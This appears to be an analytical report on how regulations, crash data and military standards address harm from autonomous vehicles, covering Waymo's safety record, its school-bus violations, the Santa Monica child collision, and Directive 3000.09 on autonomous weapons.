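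A subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11 on 10 February, less than a month after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Congress Docket (2026) listed no further action as of June. A separate transport bill, BUILD America 250, would require a safety case for automated trucks and buses that operate between states (Holland & Knight, 2026).

A draft bill that a House subcommittee discussed in January would let manufacturers certify their own safety cases, according to Smart Cities Dive. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had "grave concerns" about how much authority the bill would move to the federal government. If federal law removed state powers before NHTSA had built up its own, a California-style speed restriction might disappear with nothing to replace it.

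### A child behind a parked van

Suppose the person who runs out 6 metres ahead of the car in the earlier example is a child. The car, passing parked vans at the legal limit of 25 mph, hits the child at almost full speed. It could have stopped in time only if it had been travelling at about 14 mph or less.

| Text | What bears on the case | How the company shows compliance | Status in late 2026 |
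|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Arizona statutes | Traffic law, including due care | Written statement | In force |
| California rules | Traffic law, plus restrictions for public safety | Permit, then notices and crash reports | In force, with some parts phased in |
| UK draft principles | Proactive response to potential hazards | Simulation, track and road evidence | Draft; full framework due by late 2027 |
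| German law | Accident-avoidance system; human life first | Approval by the federal vehicle authority | In force since 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Must not cause a collision; must be as safe as a careful driver | Safety case, audits and tests | In force from early 2027 unless too many countries object |
| China's GB 44721 | Requirements built on the UN draft | Assessment against the standard | Published; applies from July 2027 |
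| US defect law | No unreasonable risk | Nothing in advance; investigation afterwards | In force |
| US braking standard | No contact with a child-sized dummy | Manufacturer's own certification | Due 2029, possibly 2031 |
| SELF DRIVE Act | No unreasonable risk | Safety case | Bill, in committee as of June |

Most of these texts could apply to the crash. They differ most in whether anyone applying them would have examined how fast the car drove beside the vans before a child was hurt.

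Texas and Arizona don't require anyone to do this. The company's statement covers due care in general, and a police officer there or in California would see the car obeying the speed limit. California could, however, restrict the car's speed on such streets if the state had noticed the danger.

A British assessor would have clearer grounds to object. The Highway Code tells drivers to go slowly on residential streets and to look out for children running out between parked cars. A car that never slows down there would do badly under both the first principle and the one on hazards, even if no child appeared during the assessment. The assessor would still have to judge whether 20 mph was slow enough.

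Under the UN rules, the requirement to reduce crash severity hardly helps this child, because the car has almost no room left to brake. The careful-driver standard matters more because it covers the car's earlier speed, which the authority can ask the manufacturer to defend in the safety case.

The American braking test closely resembles this situation, but it measures how quickly the car reacts. The tester sets the approach speed, and the layout has to leave enough room for a good system to stop. The test doesn't show whether the car would have slowed down by itself, so a car could pass it and still hit the child 6 metres ahead.

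If the car could avoid the child by steering into one of the vans, German law would require it to prioritize the child's safety. A planner that treated every collision alike might fail to do so.

### Clear rules or general standards?

Conduct rules are easier to enforce. An officer can see a car run a red light, a company can check its software against the rule, and other road users know what to expect. American law favours this kind of precision, and Sidley note that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective. A safety case does not meet that requirement, which is one reason NHTSA would need a new type of standard to require one (Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*).

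General standards cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for. No traffic law prohibited Uber from suppressing emergency braking for one second, but a reviewer with a proper safety case could have questioned that decision.

Each approach has had to borrow from the other. Texas added a power to act against vehicles that endanger the public, and California can now impose restrictions without waiting for a traffic offence. Neither power would be necessary if obeying traffic law were enough. Conversely, Britain put traffic law first among its principles, and participants in the department's workshops often found the "careful and competent" standard ambiguous. The international motoring federation welcomed the UN rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

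Consumer Reports supports the comparison with a careful driver but considers it insufficient without objective criteria. It also warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent examines them. That warning is the strongest criticism of the American proposals. A company that writes and certifies its own safety case has to think harder than one that signs a statement in Texas, but in both places the company decides whether its cars are safe enough to start driving.

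Regulators could combine the two approaches more deliberately by writing a specific rule when a safety case or a crash reveals a danger, such as a limit of 14 mph beside parked vans near schools. Companies could program that rule easily, and officers could check it with a radar gun. The rule would not protect a child who runs out from behind a hedge, so the general standard would still have to cover that case.

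## What does the road record show about lawful driving and injuries?

A law that requires only lawful driving protects people well if lawful cars rarely hurt anyone. The largest record of driverless cars on public roads suggests that obeying the law and avoiding injury usually go together. Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit and estimates that they have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But its cars have repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses without a reported collision, and in January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child while driving 8 mph below the posted limit.

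### 271 million miles without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance in the same places. Its own cars had about 180. Benchmarks such as nuPlan count only collisions that are the tested car's fault, but Waymo counts injury crashes whoever caused them, so its figure measures how often crashes injured people rather than how well the cars drove.

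| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Chance matters more when the counts are this small. If Waymo's figure for the human crash rate is right, the 95 percent interval for the reduction in injury crashes is about 84 to 97 percent for pedestrians and about 74 to 94 percent for cyclists.

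The mix of crashes fits the idea that lawful driving prevents injuries. Crashes at junctions often happen because somebody ran a light or failed to give way, and drivers who crash alone are often speeding, drunk or distracted. Waymo's cars had very few of these crashes. Front-to-rear crashes fell much less and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, presumably because other drivers can still run into the back of a car that is obeying the law.

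But we can't use these figures to separate the effect of lawful driving from that of Waymo's other advantages. Its cars look in every direction at once and never get tired, so they might have avoided many of these crashes even if they had driven as fast as everyone else.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties it serves, leaving out freeways. It then weights the human rate towards the districts where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. Finally, it allows for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which means multiplying the human count by

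1 / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 1.47

These steps are reasonable, but they affect the result. Without the last one, the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82. In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, a figure it considered conservative because it assumed only one injured person per crash. But 841 is an estimate rather than a minimum, because without the same correction it would be about 510.

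The comparison also leaves out some kinds of harm. To match police records, Waymo includes a crash only if something touched its car. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and another driver swerves round it into a cyclist, the injury doesn't count. Harm to someone also doesn't count if it happens because a robotaxi blocks the road and delays a fire engine.

Waymo does this analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The company publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, the law requires it to report crashes to NHTSA, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

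### What outside researchers found

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Waymo scales up the human crash count to allow for unreported crashes, whereas the IIHS researchers removed minor incidents from the driverless count. They read 736 crash reports from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent.

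Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers (95 percent interval 60 to 75 percent) and 81 percent fewer injury crashes (68 to 89 percent). The reduction in injury crashes almost matches Waymo's own result, although Waymo's figures for injury crashes per mile are roughly two and a half times as high as the IIHS figures, both for its own cars and for human drivers.

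The IIHS study doesn't show whether pedestrians and cyclists are safer around Waymo vehicles than around human drivers. It found one Waymo crash with a pedestrian, a rate 76 percent below the human one, but the uncertainty interval runs from 97 percent lower to 69 percent higher. It found three with cyclists, a rate 19 percent above the human one, with an interval from 62 percent lower to almost four times the human rate.

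Waymo's later mileage allows a better test. The table compares Waymo's crash counts through June 2026 with the counts expected at each study's crash rate for human drivers.

| Person hit | Waymo injury crashes | Expected, Waymo's human rate | Expected, IIHS human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | about 23 |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | about 14 |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | about 14 |

The comparison in the last column is biased against Waymo. The IIHS rates cover whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people walk, and don't allow for unreported crashes. Some of Waymo's crashes may also have been too minor for the IIHS researchers to count. Even so, Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in about 70 percent fewer crashes than expected at the IIHS rates, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They injured cyclists in about a third fewer crashes than expected, but chance could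 explain that difference. The evidence that Waymo protects pedestrians is therefore strong, but the size of the benefit to cyclists depends heavily on the baseline used.

Reed and colleagues had worried that unpredictable automated cars would be hit from behind. In the IIHS study, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval just includes zero difference.

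Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the types of crashes involving driverless and human-driven vehicles. This comparison doesn't need mileage data, so it can cover every company. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into them. Among human drivers, the two are equally common.

Jang also measured how much Waymo and other companies benefit from empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. Somebody was hurt in 28 percent of the the crashes Jang compared that involved a driverless car, and in 66 percent of those that involved a human driver. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Empty cars don't account for the fall in pedestrian injuries. Waymo also points out that its crashes with an airbag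 deployment, which don't depend on whether the car has passengers, fell by 82 percent.

Both outside studies rely on crash accounts that the companies wrote. Jang used a language model to read them, and the companies' wording apparently affected its output. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model's output matched this in only 7. People reading the same accounts could make similar mistakes.

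None of this shows how safe other companies' cars are. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

### Passing stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The rule protects children who may be crossing in front of the bus, where an overtaking driver can't see them. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, close to where students were getting off. By late January 2026, Austin's school district had documented 23 violations by Waymo cars and Atlanta's had recorded nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless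 Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

Waymo explained one cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

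The software wrongly put its rule about not blocking school buses ahead of its rule about stopping for them. Waymo corrected the order in an update that reached the whole fleet by 17 November, and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions resulting from the fault. The rule about not blocking priority vehicles had existed before August without causing this behaviour, so testing either that rule or the new prediction method alone could have missed the problem.

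Violations continued after the update, and at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

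In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. The faulty release was on the road for only about two months, compared with a year since the update, so this doesn't necessarily mean the update made things worse. But a complete fix would have left very few incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, although that period includes the summer holidays.

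#### Does it matter if nobody was hit?

CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, who pointed to the absence of collisions and said he was confident that Waymo performs better around school buses than human drivers do. He noted that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year.

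A lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. If a car passes a stopped bus 32 times without hitting anyone, the chance of a collision on each pass could still be as high as 9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The true risk is surely far lower, especially for a car that can detect pedestrians and brake for them, but 32 passes are too few to prove it. In one Austin case, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

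Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so comparing them requires a rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. The school district had counted 20 Waymo violations by 1 December, roughly a third of the way through the school year, which implies about 60 a year. If human drivers commit 10,000 a year, Waymo's cars had a lower rate only if they made up more than about 0.6 percent of the vehicles that encountered stopped buses. Waymo did not give that share in its statement.

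### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, as parents were dropping off children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the collision using video from the car and the school. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and ran across the road between her vehicle and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph with nobody inside. It braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

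The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone beside the school had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before. That is possible but not certain, because the car had recently turned at a stop sign, and 40 feet was just enough room to speed up from 15 to 17 mph and then brake.

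According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day, the nearby school and the presence of children. It will also examine the car's intended behaviour in and near school zones, "including but not limited to" whether it obeys speed limits. A car could therefore obey every speed limit and still fail to satisfy the agency. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published a conclusion by November.

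### An attentive driver at the same speed

Waymo said that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The second figure comes from a model that Waymo calls NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". For a recorded encounter, it calculates when a sober driver already looking at the hazard would have reacted in the car's place, and how fast the car would have been going at impact. This is a much higher standard than the average driver. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

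If both cars braked at 7 metres per second squared, Waymo's figures imply that its car started braking about 0.3 seconds before the simulated driver would have. Braking earlier probably spared the girl a worse injury. But the simulated driver starts at 17 mph, the speed Waymo's software had already chosen, so the model compares only what the two did after the girl appeared. It doesn't test whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly beside a line of vehicles outside a school.

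A rough calculation shows how much that choice mattered. At constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow from speed v₀ to speed v₁ is proportional to v₀² − v₁². For the Waymo car this was

17² − 6² = 253

while stopping completely from 15 mph requires only

15² = 225

With the same brakes and the same distance, a Waymo car driving at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. The simulated human would have stopped in time from about 12 mph. An attentive person driving at 12 mph could therefore have done better than a faster-reacting car driving at 17 mph.

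This calculation ignores the time brakes take to build up force, and a slower car would have reached the girl at a slightly different moment. It still suggests that, as with the parked vans, a slightly lower speed would have helped her more than a faster reaction.

A typical driver might have done worse than either. Riggs, who directs a programme on automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, points out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit in school zones, while many people don't. A faster car would have hit the child much harder. That is a good reason to prefer the Waymo car to a speeding driver, but NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo car was cautious enough.

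### Tesla robotaxis in school zones

Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) reports that on 9 October NHTSA opened a file on a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency estimates that the complaint covers about 1,000 vehicles. The evidence so far is three social media videos and four incidents in NHTSA's database, with no reported crashes or injuries.

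This is a petition under review, not yet a formal investigation. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to accept or reject it.

Tesla also sells a driver-assistance system with a "Mad Max" profile that ignores speed limits, but the driver selects that profile and remains responsible for the car. In a robotaxi, Tesla's software alone determines the speed. If the complaint is accurate, the robotaxis are breaking a rule that protects children. The lack of injuries is weak evidence about the risk because nobody outside Tesla knows how often its cars pass a school.

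### Is it enough to injure fewer people than human drivers do?

Net risk is the total harm from a system compared with a baseline such as human drivers, regardless of who suffers it. People who want it to be the main goal argue that injuries matter more than rule-breaking. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in a statement reprinted in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

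Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that deploying automated vehicles when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Suppose human drivers injure 1,000 people a year in a city, and that a system that would prevent 20 percent of those injuries is ready now, while one that would prevent 80 percent will be ready in five years. Using the first system until then would prevent 200 injuries a year, or 1,000 over the five years.

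That argument holds only if using the weaker system doesn't delay the better one. In the same example, the city would prevent 200 injuries a year instead of 800 during a delay, so a two-year delay would result in 1,200 more injuries, which would outweigh the gain. Such a delay is plausible. Teoh and colleagues note that the Uber and Cruise crashes damaged public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes.

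Koopman and Widen object to net risk mainly because a fall in total harm can hide an increase in harm to one group, such as pedestrians, and a good average can hide individual acts of negligent driving.

Waymo's data largely answer the first objection for its own cars. Pedestrian injury crashes fell by more than injury crashes as a whole, and remain well below the human rate even with the IIHS baseline. With that baseline, it is unclear whether the same is true for cyclists. The objection still applies to companies that publish no mileage, because nobody can check whether their cars have shifted risk onto people outside them.

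The second objection is harder to answer with averages. The school-bus violations injured nobody, so they don't affect Waymo's injury rate. Even if one of those cars had hit a child, the 82 percent reduction would have changed by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A company that watched only the injury rate would have almost no reason to fix the fault.

Supporters of net risk can reply that strict enforcement may injure more people than it protects. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in Austin have about 2.7 more injury crashes per million miles than its robotaxis. If people drove the robotaxis' miles instead, a suspension could easily cause more injuries than it prevented. This estimate favors Waymo, since nobody would drive the miles that its cars cover empty between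 passengers, but it is a serious argument against a blanket suspension.

Waymo could make its cars stay behind stopped school buses without giving up any of the safety benefits elsewhere, so those benefits don't justify leaving the fault alone. Net risk is useful for deciding whether a fleet should be on the road, but it is a poor test of a dangerous behaviour that the company can correct separately.

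Robotaxis could also add traffic, which Teoh and colleagues warn could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population. On Waymo's figures, though, injury crashes would increase only if robotaxis drove more than about 5.6 miles for each mile of human driving they replaced.

Neither Waymo nor the IIHS researchers treat a lower crash rate than that of human drivers as proof that a system is safe enough. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether software is ready for release, then uses the crash record to check that decision afterward.

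### How many miles would show fewer deaths?

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 cases of human drivers being in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, which is one per 45 million miles. Using the same rule as for the British fleets, a company would need about

3 × 45 million ≈ 136 million

miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars have fewer than human drivers. With one fatal crash it would need about 215 million miles, and with two, about 285 million. These figures count a crash even if the other driver caused it.

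Waymo has driven 271 million miles but says this is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths. It reports deaths together with serious injuries, and estimates that its vehicles had 95 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58.

A company needs more miles to support a stronger claim. To show that its cars have at least 80 percent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, it would need about 680 million miles without a fatal crash. If a quarter of fatal crashes killed a pedestrian, it would need about 540 million miles without a pedestrian death to show any improvement for pedestrians.

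Simulation can provide earlier evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that lawful driving prevents many deaths, though Waymo ran the simulation itself and included only crashes that human drivers had already had.

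All of these mileage figures hold only if the cars drive the same way throughout, but Waymo mostly combines results across software versions. The release behind the school-bus recall reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and Waymo had replaced it by mid-November. A release that made fatal crashes more likely could also be replaced before anyone noticed a change in the totals.

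## How do military requirements for autonomy limit harm to civilians?

Like a robotaxi company, an army can aim never to hurt anyone with its supply trucks, but it can't set that aim for its weapons, so military requirements treat the two differently. If an unarmed self-driving truck might hit a bystander, American engineers rate the risk, reduce it and ask an official to accept the remaining risk. For weapons, the law of war forbids attacks directed at civilians. It allows an attack on a military target even if the attack will probably kill some civilians, provided that the expected harm to them isn't excessive compared with the military advantage.

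Both kinds of requirement depend on somebody knowing that there are people nearby.

### An unarmed supply truck

If the US Army sends self-driving trucks through a village, one of them could hit a villager. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, addresses this risk. It covers accidents, meaning unintentional death, injury or damage. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on American defence procurement, engineers must consider possible effects on the public as well as on military personnel.

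Engineers give each hazard a severity category from 1 to 4 and a probability level from A to F. Category 1, "catastrophic", includes any accident that could kill someone. The US Air Force (2014) explains in a presentation on the standard that the two ratings form a code, such as 1C, and that a matrix turns each code into a risk level. The standard defines the probability levels in words and gives example numerical ranges. For an accident that could kill someone, the matrix gives the following risk levels.

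| Chance that one truck has the accident in its working life | Level | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10 | A, frequent | High |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | B, probable | High |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | C, occasional | High |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | D, remote | Serious |
| Less than 1 in a million | E, improbable | Medium |
| None, because the hazard is gone | F, eliminated | Eliminated |

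An entry for the villager might look like this, with invented probabilities:

- Hazard: the truck fails to stop for a person who walks out from behind a parked vehicle.
- Severity: 1, because the impact could kill.
- Probability at first: 1 in 200 over the truck's life, which is level C. The code is 1C and the risk is high.
- Measures: a limit of 10 mph in villages, and a separate braking system with its own sensors.
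- Probability afterwards: 1 in 5,000, which is level D. The code is 1D and the risk is serious.
- Acceptance: a senior procurement official accepts the remaining risk before the trucks use the road.

This is a harm-avoidance requirement because it applies regardless of whether the truck was obeying traffic law or who was at fault. A potentially fatal hazard cannot be rated "low", however small its probability, so someone has to sign off on it. Texas requires less of a robotaxi company, which can sign one general statement about all its risks.

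The matrix is coarse, though, because level D covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. In a fleet of 1,000 trucks, a 1 in 1,100 chance of a death per truck means about one death over the life of the fleet, while a 1 in 900,000 chance almost certainly means none. Both count as serious. A programme at the top of level D gets no better rating until it has made the truck about a thousand times safer.

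According to AcqNotes, engineers should still eliminate the hazard if they can, and otherwise reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". This leaves plenty of room to argue about how much to slow a truck for safety. Under the standard, the truck's future military users have a say in accepting serious and high risks, but the villagers do not.

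A truck that stops for anyone standing in the road is easy to ambush, which is one argument for accepting more risk to civilians. The argument is strong when soldiers are in the cab. With nobody aboard, the army would lose only the truck and its cargo in an ambush, so the case for driving on towards a person in the road is much weaker. Designers who copy the rules for crewed convoys might miss this difference.

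The standard sets further requirements for software, because engineers can rarely estimate how often a program will fail. It rates software by how much control it has and how bad an accident it could cause. Software that drives a heavy truck with no crew falls into the strictest class. Developers of such software must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out detailed safety tests. The tests matter more if the truck recognises people with a neural network, because the network's behaviour comes from its training and analysing the code reveals little about it.

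None of this helps if nobody lists the hazard. Uber's engineers would have listed pedestrians, and perhaps jaywalkers, but they may not have listed a person whom the software keeps reclassifying.

### What the law of war requires

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, provides the main protection for civilians from armed vehicles. A standard for preventing accidents can't fill this role because armed vehicles are meant to hurt people. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the three most relevant rules. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not cause civilians excessive harm, and must do what they feasibly can to protect them.

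Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition depot on the edge of a town.

Under the rule of distinction, the commander may never target civilians. The commander may attack the depot but not the houses next to it, unless the enemy is using the houses for military purposes.

The rule of proportionality requires the commander to compare the civilian harm expected from the attack with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. The law doesn't specify how much advantage justifies a given amount of harm. The attack may be lawful even if two people who live next door will probably die, but it almost certainly isn't if the depot is nearly empty and forty people will probably die.

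The rule of precautions requires the commander to look for ways to reduce the harm. If the neighbours leave for work at eight and the depot will still be there at nine, the commander should wait. A smaller bomb or a warning might also help. If children arrive just before the attack, the commander may have to cancel it.

The legal rule allows an attack that harms civilians if the harm is not excessive relative to the target's military value. If the rule banned all such harm, an army could protect any depot by moving families in beside it, and armies that expected to lose a war by obeying the rule would probably ignore it. The rule's weakness is that the attacker judges the target's value, often using secret information, so outsiders find it hard to show that harm was excessive.

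The rules differ a lot in how well they suit software. Distinction resembles a hard constraint in a car's planner, which no amount of progress along the route can outweigh. Proportionality is closer to a reward function because it weighs harm against a benefit, but nobody has specified the weights. Sensors also can't measure the benefit, since the value of destroying a depot, for example, depends on what the commander plans to do next. Precautions resemble the duty of care, and most attempts to turn that duty into code have failed.

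Proportionality and precautions also depend on what the attacker could reasonably expect, so the number of people an attack kills does not by itself show whether it was lawful.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), often called Directive 3000.09, sets American policy for weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that President Trump issued a memo in June 2026 requiring an update.

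The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover the supply truck. According to GlobalSpec, which catalogues technical standards, the 2012 edition had the same exclusion. If the army mounts a gun on the truck, the directive applies, but it refers designers back to MIL-STD-882E for the risk that the truck runs somebody over.

#### Human judgment

The directive's best-known clause requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A system that defends a ship against a swarm of missiles may have only seconds to fire, and waiting for approval could sink the ship. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so officials have to decide what it means for each weapon they review.

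How much the operator decides depends on how specific the instructions are. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if the operator selects a particular formation of tanks and the weapon attacks only those. If the operator instead selects a model of tank and the weapon searches for tanks of that model, the directive classes it as autonomous. The software then also determines whether an object is a tank or a farmer's tractor.

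#### Time, area and testing

The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Engineers can test this by giving the weapon a boundary and a deadline and checking what it does at each. The directive doesn't limit how large the area may be or how long the weapon may search it.

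Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it, and look for unanticipated behaviour. When developers change the software after the first operational tests, testers must check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features. A software change of this kind caused Waymo's school-bus fault.

#### What counts as a failure

The directive requires designers to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". These include attacks on people or objects the commander didn't intend to target, and collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

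The glossary defines "minimise" as reducing the risk to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, but not "by never engaging targets". A planner that ranks avoiding harm above everything else will keep a car parked, and this definition rules out the military equivalent. That is reasonable for a weapon, but someone must still decide what level of risk is acceptable. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but does not specify any.

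Before a weapon enters full development, senior officials must verify that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". This is the closest the directive comes to a separate requirement to protect bystanders. Neither the policy section nor the review criteria mention civilians by name, and the checks before fielding don't repeat this requirement. The directive protects civilians mainly by requiring everyone to follow the law of war. In December 2023, the department issued a separate instruction on civilian harm, 3000.17, which covers military operations in general.

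An engineer could test some of these clauses much more easily than others.

| Requirement | What a test can show | What somebody else has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within a set time and area, or stop or ask | What the weapon does at the limits | How wide the limits should be |
| Give operators a clear interface | Whether trained operators can read it and switch functions off | Who counts as trained |
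| Keep safety features working after an update | Whether they still work | Which features are critical |
| Minimise unintended engagements | How often they happen in trials | How often is acceptable |
| Account for risks to non-targets | How often the weapon hits dummy civilians | How much risk the target justifies |
| Allow appropriate human judgment | How much time and information the operator gets | How much is appropriate |
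| Comply with the law of war | Facts that a legal review needs, such as accuracy | Whether an attack would be lawful |

The trials in the fourth and fifth rows give a useful measurement only if they include people who look and behave like civilians. A weapon tested only on tanks and empty ground will have a perfect record with non-targets because there were none to hit, just as the cars in the Urban Challenge never hit a pedestrian because there were none on the course.

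#### Who checks

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group to approve them again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised weapons that defend autonomous vehicles against equipment rather than people. An example is a gun that shoots down drones attacking a self-driving truck while an operator supervises it. A missed shot could still land in the village, and the ordinary legal review and testing would have to deal with that risk.

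Outsiders can't easily tell how the senior review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 congressional report that found no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

There is a little more evidence about military AI in general. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project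 once it was in use.

Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Several were not weapons, so the directive may not apply to them. The finding on monitoring is still worrying because the directive relies on monitoring to catch dangers that appear only after fielding. The office that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of those posts were filled as of February 2026.

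### The school in Minab

In 2026 an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

The Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike. It has told Bloomberg that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", so Directive 3000.09 may not have applied.

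The case still shows how much any rule about civilians depends on information. Several kinds of mistake could send a weapon to a school.

Suppose a database wrongly listed a school as part of the naval base next door. A check for distinction would pass because the record describes a military building, and a check for proportionality would pass because the record shows no children. The weapon could hit exactly the point its operators chose, and the log would show no errors. A car's planner has the same problem when the perception software mislabels an object, except that the car's sensors scan the road again many times a second.

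The children in that case would count as victims of an "unintended engagement" under the directive's definition, since no commander meant to attack them. But testing the weapon more thoroughly would not have helped, because the error would have happened before launch. The rule on precautions could have protected them, because it requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target.

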